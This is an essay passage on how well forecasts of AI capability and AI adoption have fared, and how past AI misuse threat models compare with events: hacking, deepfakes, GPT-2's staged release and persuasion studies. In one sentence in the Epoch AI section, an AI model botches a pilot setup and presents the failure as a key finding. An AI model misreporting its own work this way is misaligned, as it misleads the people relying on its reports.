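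None of these has resolved, so we can't yet tell whether the panel's experts, who underestimated capability, did better or worse on use. Questions about wider consequences will take even longer to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists consider how much rapid progress might add to life expectancy, which nobody will be able to check for many years.

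Some of the use questions were also harder to write. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in schools because too many panellists misunderstood it. They also won't score a question about whether AI's effect on society by 2040 will be more like that of credit cards, electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because they consider the answer inherently subjective.

The question about work hours did have an earlier date, the end of 2025, for which the experts forecast 4%. They had seen an estimate of 2% for late 2024, so they expected use to double. But the researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. The midpoint of that range is 4.1%, slightly above the experts' forecast for a year later. If the experts had expected the same ninefold growth from 4.1% instead of 2%, their forecast for 2030 would have been 37%, not 18%.

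More use of AI might not raise this number. One panellist asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI. If it counts as 30 minutes, AI could take over more of a lawyer's work while the share of hours worked with AI barely changes.

The experts don't seem to have found adoption much harder to predict than capability. For 2030, the typical expert's range was 52% to 93% for FrontierMath, 8% to 35% for driverless trips and 9% to 28% for work hours. In terms of odds, the top of the range is about 12 times the bottom for FrontierMath, 6 times for driverless trips and 4 times for work hours. FrontierMath's ratio is larger partly because its scores are capped at 100%, and odds rise steeply near that limit. But if adoption is harder to predict, as is commonly claimed, the experts should probably have given wider ranges for it.

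The driverless taxi forecast is the only adoption forecast we can roughly check in advance. Murphy and colleagues estimate that Americans take 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, so the experts' forecast of 7% would be about 6.7 million trips a week. Waymo provided 500,000 a week in spring 2026. At its earlier pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach 6.7 million around the middle of 2028, too late for the experts' forecast. The superforecasters expected only 2% in 2027, or 1.9 million trips a week, which Waymo would reach by about the middle of that year at the same pace. Trips with Tesla and other companies also count, so the experts could still be right. However, Waymo's growth in California has been much slower than its earlier pace.

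One of the more cautious panellists argued that Waymo's technology could not spread cheaply because engineers had to adapt it to each region, down to individual junctions. That argument looks wrong, because Waymo has since expanded from five cities to 15 within a year. The low forecast it supported may still prove more accurate, because the number of trips also depends on how many cars Waymo can run in each city and how many passengers choose them.

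## Why uses are often harder to foresee, and when they are not

Most forecasts of use, like those about driverless taxi trips, depend on people's choices as well as on the technology. This is the simplest reason to expect forecasts of use to fail more often than forecasts of capability, but it doesn't always apply.

### Chains and alternative routes

Suppose a forecaster predicts that within five years law firms will charge less for a simple will because of AI. She thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to draft one reliably. If it can, she gives a 70% chance that somebody will sell a good product. If somebody does, she gives a 50% chance that most firms will adopt it, and if they do, a 50% chance that they will pass the savings on to clients. The probability that all four things happen is

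0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

Her prediction will probably fail, even though each step has at least a 50% chance. She can still be a good forecaster. If she says 16% and is well calibrated, she can expect a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the capability step alone and 0.25 for a fair coin. Forecasters go wrong when they say 50% or more because every step seems plausible, instead of multiplying the probabilities. Multiplying also magnifies small errors. If each of her four probabilities were ten percentage points too low, the right answer would be 29%, almost twice her 16%.

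The economic historian Joel Mokyr described a company's version of this chain in a comment on Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). The company has to ask whether anybody can solve the technical problem, whether it can solve the problem itself, whether it can do so first, and whether the product will sell and at what price. Mokyr added that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year. The company has already made these products, so most of the remaining risk is whether people will buy them.

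The arithmetic works the other way when an outcome can come about by several routes. Simple wills could also get cheaper because a start-up sells them directly to the public, because banks give them away, because a court publishes a free tool, or because people ask a chatbot. If each of these five routes has a 16% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58

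The routes aren't fully independent, because they all need AI that can draft a will. Allowing for that lowers the probability to about 56%. It could be much lower if they also all depended on the same court ruling. Still, a forecast that wills will get cheaper is much more likely to be right than one that also specifies how. People who expected to hear concerts at home by telephone were right that they would hear concerts at home, but radio, records and streaming supplied them instead, so being right would not have helped anyone who had invested in the telephone wires.

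Capability forecasts can often come true in several ways. For example, a forecast that some AI system will reach 80% on a test comes true whichever company builds the system and whatever method it uses. Forecasts like this may prove more accurate than forecasts that name one particular use simply because they are broader.

### Missing data

Extending a trend was one of the more accurate methods in several of the studies above, but it requires past measurements. Researchers can create these for a capability by running old AI models on a new test, which is how METR's trend can start in 2019. Measurements of how people use a product can't start before the product exists. Stack Overflow's figures on AI tools begin in 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces a tool for exploring how people use ChatGPT, built on data about 8.3 million messages. The tool appeared almost four years after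 ChatGPT.

This problem shrinks as a use spreads and people start to count it. It also affects capability forecasts, because a new benchmark has little history and an old one stops being informative once AI solves nearly all of it.

### Inventions that depend on other inventions

Rosenberg, an economist at Stanford, argued that people often fail to foresee what an invention will be used for, even after it works, partly because its value may depend on a second invention. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never been important in communications. Glass fibres that could carry light existed in the early 1960s but were not yet good enough for telephone calls, so to see the laser's value to a telephone company, the lawyers would also have had to predict the progress of glass fibre.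 In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

Organisations may also have to change before an invention is much use to them. Electric generators were on sale by the early 1880s, but only 25% of American factories used electric power in 1910. Twenty years later 75% did. Owners had laid out their factories around a steam engine or water wheel, and were reluctant to abandon buildings that still worked, so the early adopters were mostly new industries. Rosenberg dates the first significant gains in productivity to the 1920s, some 40 years after generators went on sale.

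Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, and they reported few layoffs but less hiring. A forecaster who knew exactly what Claude could do would still have had to guess which companies would reorganise. Because Anthropic interviewed its own customers, the interviews don't show how many companies tried AI and found no valuable use for it.

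Some of Rosenberg's examples are weaker evidence than they seem for the common claim that uses are harder to foresee. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, is famous for rejecting the idea in the 1940s that computers would have a large market. But the ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at the same time. Rosenberg thinks Watson may not have been far wrong about the demand for machines like that. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become, which is a mistake about capability. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of computing at Harvard, made a clearer mistake about use. In 1956 he said it would be an amazing coincidence if the logic of a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

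Luc Soete, another economist who commented on the paper, suspected that historians remember certain inventions because their effects were surprising. Rosenberg had deliberately chosen important inventions, but he had not listed all the important ones and counted how many had surprising effects. Soete also thought that the amount of uncertainty differs between fields. Research on the next generation of chips follows a fairly straight path, while research on new drugs is largely trial and error. Albright and Kott each found that forecast accuracy also varies a great deal between fields.

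### Other people's decisions

Mokyr thought Rosenberg had left out resistance. Inventors have to ask whether their invention will work, but also how the neighbours will react, whether regulators will approve it and whether somebody could sue. Neighbours burned down the workshop of Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented a sewing machine in France. Buyers can be an obstacle too. Concorde was a great success as an aircraft, but by Rosenberg's account it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

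People also react to forecasts. If Hinton's warning put students off radiology, their reaction made his forecast less accurate. Reactions can also make a forecast come true. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, became a target that chip companies planned to meet. Moore's law is a forecast of capability, so reactions can affect forecasts of capability as well as forecasts of use.

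Outcomes that depend on human choice can still be predictable. By Mokyr's figure, someone who predicts that every new breakfast cereal will fail will be right 70% of the time, even if nobody knows which ones will survive. When millions of people decide separately, their whims largely cancel out. A single judge or regulator is probably harder to forecast, because one decision can open or close a whole market.

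### Test scores and paid work

Forecasters who start from test scores may expect too much use too soon, because AI often does better on tests than at work. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a measure of work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the nonprofit developed it with Scale Labs to measure how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human graders compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

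When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about 6 of the 240 projects. One reader of an Epoch AI article pointed out that GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the index but 57 to 58% on a broad set of cognitive tests. A forecast based on those tests that AI could do half of all freelance work would have been far too high.

Concluding from the 2.5% that freelancers were safe for years would also have been a mistake, because the best score was 16.1% eight months after the launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Two other leading models scored about 21% in the same table, so a client's choice of model would matter a lot. The index doesn't record whether clients hire AI, so even the 41.3% measures only capability, though it is more relevant than an exam score.

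Freelance projects come with a brief and the necessary files, whereas employees often have to work out for themselves what is needed. Epoch AI therefore tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing.

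Epoch AI published another round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A simple model shows how a score of 82% can go with no acceptable work at all. Suppose a task has ten requirements, a manager accepts the work only if it meets all of them, and the AI meets each one independently with probability *q*. The chance of acceptable work is *q*¹⁰:

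| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of acceptable work |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If real work is like this, use could stay very low for a while and then rise quickly, even if test results improve steadily. A forecaster who extended the trend in use would miss the change. Epoch AI has already seen such a change with one task. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. But this model of work is too strict for many jobs. Programmers, for example, used AI widely long before it was reliable, because they could correct its mistakes.

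Tests can also make AI look less useful than it is. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* examines APEX-Agents, a set of tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. Part of the review process used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how much this made them differ from ordinary work.

### How slow is diffusion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine several of these causes into one argument. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is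 diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these stages move at different speeds. Where mistakes are dangerous or costly, they expect diffusion to lag decades behind capability, because there are limits to how fast organisations and regulators can change. Their view still allows for large effects, since they also call electricity and the internet "normal". In slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that we can't determine from tests of models whether products are useful. If they are right, forecasters who reason from capability will usually predict use too early, as car companies did with driverless cars.

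The best reply is that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% to 79% in two years, while electrification in American factories took twenty years to go from 25% to 75%. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Price is probably one reason. Epoch AI estimates that AI is getting 13 times cheaper each year, faster than any other transformative technology. Soete made a similar objection to Rosenberg in 1996, arguing that computing was getting cheaper faster than electricity had, so he saw no reason computers should take as long to bring benefits.

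These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because using a tool is much easier than reorganizing a factory or a hospital around it. The revised estimate that Americans used generative AI in 1.6% to 6.6% of their working hours in late 2024 suggests that even where many people used it, they used it for little of their work. But the speed of adoption among programmers shows that we shouldn't assume a lag of decades for every use of AI. That assumption fits best where a mistake could kill someone, though even there, driverless taxis have reached 15 American cities.

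According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in forms, updates customer records and organises calendars. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. This is close to what Narayanan described, but someone would still have to check the assistant's work, so whether it meets his condition is arguably still open.

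Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from those brought by past technologies. The early pace of adoption is also a poor guide to how far adoption will go.

### Why early growth doesn't show where adoption will end

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off when most of the people who want the technology have it. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

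*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *A*₀) / *A*₀) × e^(−*rt*))

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of people using the technology after *t* years, *A*₀ is the starting share, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the early growth rate. While few people use the technology, the curve is almost exactly exponential and the ceiling barely affects it. Growth slows as adoption approaches *K*.

Suppose two applications both start with 0.5% of the population and at first double about once a year (*r* = 0.7). One will eventually reach 20% of people and the other 80%:

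| Years from start | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 12.6% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 69.9% |

After two years, the difference between the two applications is too small for an ordinary survey to detect, but after ten, one has more than three times as many users as the other. The growth rate is therefore enough for a two-year forecast, but a ten-year forecast depends on how many people will ever want the application, and the early figures contain almost no information about that.

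Slower growth suggests that use is near its ceiling, but it can have other causes. Waymo's rides in California may be growing more slowly because most people who want a driverless taxi already take one, or because the company has sent its new cars elsewhere. The ceiling itself rises when the price falls, and it can collapse when something better comes along, as it did for Budapest's telephone newspaper after radio arrived.

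### When forecasts of use do well

Use should be easiest to forecast over short periods when adoption is already under way. OpenAI's estimates of ChatGPT's future users became much more accurate once there was a growth curve to extend, and Vinton Cerf's 1992 forecast of the number of Americans online may have been so accurate partly because the Internet was already growing quickly. Subjects that change slowly, such as population, are also easier to forecast.

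Broad outcomes are also easier to foresee than specific uses. Rosenberg was not optimistic that people would get much better at foreseeing uses. Yet when computers had had little visible effect on productivity, he reasoned from the history of electricity that their great economic benefits "may still lie before us". Soete was growing suspicious of such analogies. American productivity growth then sped up for about a decade, and economists credit computers with much of the increase. Rosenberg could anticipate the gains without knowing whether they would come from online shops, better stock control or something else.

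None of this helps much with a use that nobody has tried yet, because there is no trend to extend and a broad forecast may not show people what to prepare for.

### When forecasts of capability do badly

Capability forecasts can fail badly when engineers find a new method. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed little more than one. Rosenberg writes that within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee had overestimated the weight by a factor of almost 40 on a purely technical question in its members' field.

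AI made a similar jump in September 2026. The newsletter Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", meaning it passes information through some of the same layers more than once. It scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, and 97.6% was above the typical range that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given for 2030. It is unclear how much of the jump came from the new design, but Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was also above the trend from before Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

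A jump in capability can also make forecasts of use wrong, but usually with a delay, because companies must first buy the new model, learn to check its work and perhaps reorganise around it. In the year after a jump, the number of companies using AI may therefore be easier to forecast than the next test score.

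## What AI threat models predicted and what happened

Some published predictions of AI misuse are now old enough to check. Each combines three forecasts that can be scored separately: that a capability will exist, that people will use it to do harm, and that the harm will be large.

### The scenarios of 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), one of the first broad surveys of how people might misuse AI. The researchers included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, who later commissioned Hypermind's benchmark forecasts. The survey describes 19 scenarios, with eight on computer security, five on physical attacks and six on politics. It covers only technology that had at least been demonstrated or was plausible within five years, by February 2023. The researchers wrote that the scenarios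 were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen, but anyone who uses such a list to choose safeguards is treating it as a forecast.

The table grades the first two scenarios in each of the three groups. Choosing them by position avoids picking out famous successes or failures, though the likeliest scenarios may come first in each group. Harm counts as large if it has affected thousands of people or changed a national outcome.

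| Scenario | Does the capability exist? | Do people use it this way? | Is the harm large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tailors messages and impersonates people to trick a chosen victim | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI finds software flaws for attackers | Yes | Yes, in some documented cases | Not clearly |
| Terrorists turn commercial AI systems, such as drones, into weapons | Yes | Drones, but mostly with human pilots | Not from the AI |
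| AI lets unskilled people carry out skilled physical attacks | Yes | No well-known case | No |
| States automate surveillance to suppress dissent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic fake videos show leaders saying things they never said | Yes | Yes | Not so far |

Brundage and colleagues suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. The grade for harm is only "probably" because nobody knows how much fraud would have happened without AI.

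The evidence about hacking comes mainly from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it described a campaign by a Chinese state-backed group against about 30 targets. The group used Claude for most of the work but got into only a few of them. These reports show that people use AI for hacking, but not how often, because a company can report only the misuse it notices and can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

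The forecasts about surveillance were the most accurate. Human Rights Watch described in 2019 how police in Xinjiang used a central data platform that flagged people for investigation. These forecasts were also among the easier ones to make, because China was already building such systems in 2018.

The two physical scenarios were the least accurate. Armed groups use commercial drones widely, but mostly with human pilots, as Islamic State did before 2018. A human pilot is usually good enough, so AI adds little. Brundage and colleagues gave self-aiming rifles as an example of a weapon for unskilled attackers. These rifles were on sale before 2018, but they have not become a common weapon for terrorists. Unskilled people did gain new abilities in computer crime. Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes someone with little technical skill who sold ransomware that Claude had helped to write.

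In this sample, all six capabilities exist, people use four of them roughly as predicted, and two of those four misuses have caused, or probably caused, large harm. Some decline from step to step is inevitable, as it was with Wise's inventions and their effects, so this is weaker evidence for the common claim than it looks. The separate rates for use (four of six) and large harm (two of four) are more informative, but another six scenarios could easily give different ones. The wording also favours capability, since a single demonstration is enough to show that AI can do something.

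The forecasts would have earned worse grades in February 2023, when the five years ended, because the Arup fraud and the hacking cases came between one and three years later. Some forecasts of misuse are still hard to check. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The researchers knew of no publicly documented case, but noted that it is often hard to tell whether a person, a simple program or AI is behind an attack.

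### What quiet years can show

The missing terrorist attacks raise an objection. Some threat models are about rare catastrophes, and a few years without one may mean very little. If the chance of an attack is *p* each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is

P(no attack) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of an attack were 20% each year, eight quiet years would happen only about 17% of the time, so they are fairly good evidence that the risk was lower. With a 2% chance they would happen 85% of the time, and with a 0.2% chance 98% of the time. Eight quiet years therefore barely help distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.2% risk, a difference that matters a great deal if an attack could kill thousands of people. The formula also holds only if the risk stays constant. If AI became capable enough to help with an attack only last year, the earlier quiet years are almost irrelevant.

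None of the 19 scenarios is about biological weapons, which AI companies now treat as one of the main dangers of their models. This omission would not lower a score based only on past harm, because nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that relied on AI.

Another objection is that a warning may prevent the harm it predicts. Brundage and colleagues described the attacks they expected if nobody developed adequate defences, so some of those attacks may not have happened because the defences worked. We can't rule this out in general, but we can sometimes test it. If a particular safeguard prevented the harm, the harm should appear where that safeguard is missing or has been removed.

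### Holding back GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for disinformation and other malicious purposes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI would release larger versions in stages and study the risks and benefits between releases. In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the second-largest version could still change its plans. It released the full model in November.

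By then, OpenAI had evidence that GPT-2 could be misused, at least in basic ways. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

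The staged release of GPT-2 could explain why nobody seemed to misuse the full model before November 2019, but it can't explain the lack of apparent misuse after that, when anyone could download it. Other organisations had also released larger language models since August. If holding GPT-2 back had prevented a wave of disinformation, the wave should have followed the release, and there is no sign that it did. Publicity about the danger may have made readers or websites more careful, but that seems a weak explanation for so little misuse.

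OpenAI also forecast in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely if AI-written text became more reliable and coherent, and this forecast has done better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives tried to place almost 100 of these fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. The misuse OpenAI predicted did happen, though years after GPT-2. The number of articles doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

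People still disagree about whether OpenAI was right to be careful. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company as having treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 report and later a policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Part of the disagreement is over two different questions, whether serious harm was likely and whether waiting was sensible. If OpenAI had thought there was a 5% chance of serious harm and that waiting nine months would have few downsides, waiting could have been sensible even though the harm was unlikely and did not happen.

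At the time, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and OpenAI was creating one. Setting an example is a reason to practise caution, but it doesn't make the forecast of misuse more accurate.

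### The misuse that OpenAI found

OpenAI soon learned much more about misuse, because from June 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers and could see what customers did with it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, or had not expected them to be so common. Its examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

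The wrong forecast had led to at least one weak safeguard. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI had foreseen that people would use GPT-3 to mislead others, but it came to think that short posts that spread or promote misleading content were a greater danger than long articles.

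The 2022 review doesn't show that disinformation was rare. Professional propagandists probably hide better than people selling fake medicine, and OpenAI may have kept some of them away by reviewing customers' plans and limiting how much they could use the model. The review also gave no numbers for each kind of misuse, although OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share some. Still, nobody could have learned about the medical spam by testing GPT-3's abilities, because a test would only have confirmed that a model known to write fluent English could write an advertisement.

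### Election deepfakes before and during 2024

Warnings about AI disinformation became much stronger before the 2024 elections, which many people expected to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was making it worse.

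Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, had predicted that AI would not cause a disaster of this kind. They argued that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no easier to spread. After the American election, they examined all 78 cases of AI use in *WIRED*'s worldwide database. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of them involved no intent to deceive. The most common honest use was campaigning. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters.

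Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, without AI, similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of false claims about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. Propagandists, like armed groups with drones, often had an older method that worked well enough.

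This is good evidence that AI was not necessary for most election disinformation, but it has weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own prediction, and they had to judge what the makers of each fake intended. The total of 78 cases also seems very low for a year of elections around the world. They acknowledge that the database may have missed many, though another list that began earlier has only 133. Finally, a fake costs little to make without AI, but we can't infer much from that about what happens if someone makes thousands.

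One case from 2024 supports the objection that warnings can prevent harm. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt. A jury acquitted the consultant in 2025, after the election. The quick response may well have deterred other American consultants, but deterrence is a less convincing explanation for the small number of effective fakes elsewhere, because an American regulator can't easily fine an anonymous group abroad.

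### The American midterms of 2026

Two years later, AI-generated political ads had become common. Researchers at Wesleyan University tracked them during the campaign, and newspapers reported later figures:

| Date in 2026 | AI-generated ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | More than 200 | More than $137 million |

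The May figure is from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures are from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count is from Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026), and the October spending is from Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). All these figures are probably too low, because many states don't require campaigns to label AI content. The rise overstates the trend, because campaigns run more ads of every kind as an election approaches.

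The forecast that AI fakes would become part of election campaigns therefore came true, but about two years late and in an unexpected form. Many warnings were about secret fakes that voters would mistake for real recordings, but most of the ads the researchers found came from known sponsors, and 48% of those found by May carried a notice that AI had helped make them. One group published six AI-generated ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico talks about his whiteness and masculinity while a woman hurries three children past. The ad misrepresents him, but it is closer to a cartoon than a forged recording.

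*Generative Propaganda* (2025) helps to explain why campaigns behave like this. It finds that influencers and political consultants usually make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because they want to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is instead about the cost of spreading content. Both explanations concern people's incentives, which a test of how realistic the fakes are would not measure.

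There is little evidence that the ads changed the result. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Talarico won despite being one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most. His win is only weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. Republicans sponsored most of the AI ads and also lost many other races, but an unpopular party can lose even if its ads work.

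Refusals by AI tools can't be the main reason fakes had so little visible effect, because anyone who wanted a realistic fake could get one. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested the tools' safeguards between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that all six chatbots refused to endorse false claims about elections. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced something convincing, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. By October, two of the tools had become easier to misuse.

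Counting fakes also leaves out the harm done if voters start to doubt real footage, which experts worry about in Josephine Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026). The 2018 report also warned of this, and said people could more easily deny real evidence against them. Scoring this forecast would require surveys of trust over many years, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from other reasons for distrust.

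### Persuasive ability and political effect

In October 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. This capability forecast has done well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and human experts argued for political positions in written conversations with British volunteers. The humans included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000. AI still changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7.

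AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gave. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. That was still larger than the humans' effect, which was no longer detectable. The researchers paid participants, and a conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long debating public policy with an AI outside a study.

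Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

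Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so hidden persuasion could have had no effect on support for the payment.

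We can divide the tenfold gap into two parts. The instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. The overall effect is roughly this share multiplied by the effect on each person reached:

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.07

If the hidden arguments had worked as well as the open conversation on everyone they reached, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. So failing to reach people cut the effect by about half, and the weakness of the arguments cut it by a further factor of five. The chatbot's hidden remarks about the policy averaged about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade by giving a lot of information, since a chatbot can't say much about politics without the user noticing.

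Velez and colleagues struggled to reach people, even though they had chosen a policy related to work and money, which people often discuss with chatbots. After five weeks, only a third of users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. By the end, 40% still hadn't encountered it. Some users also noticed the bias and became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

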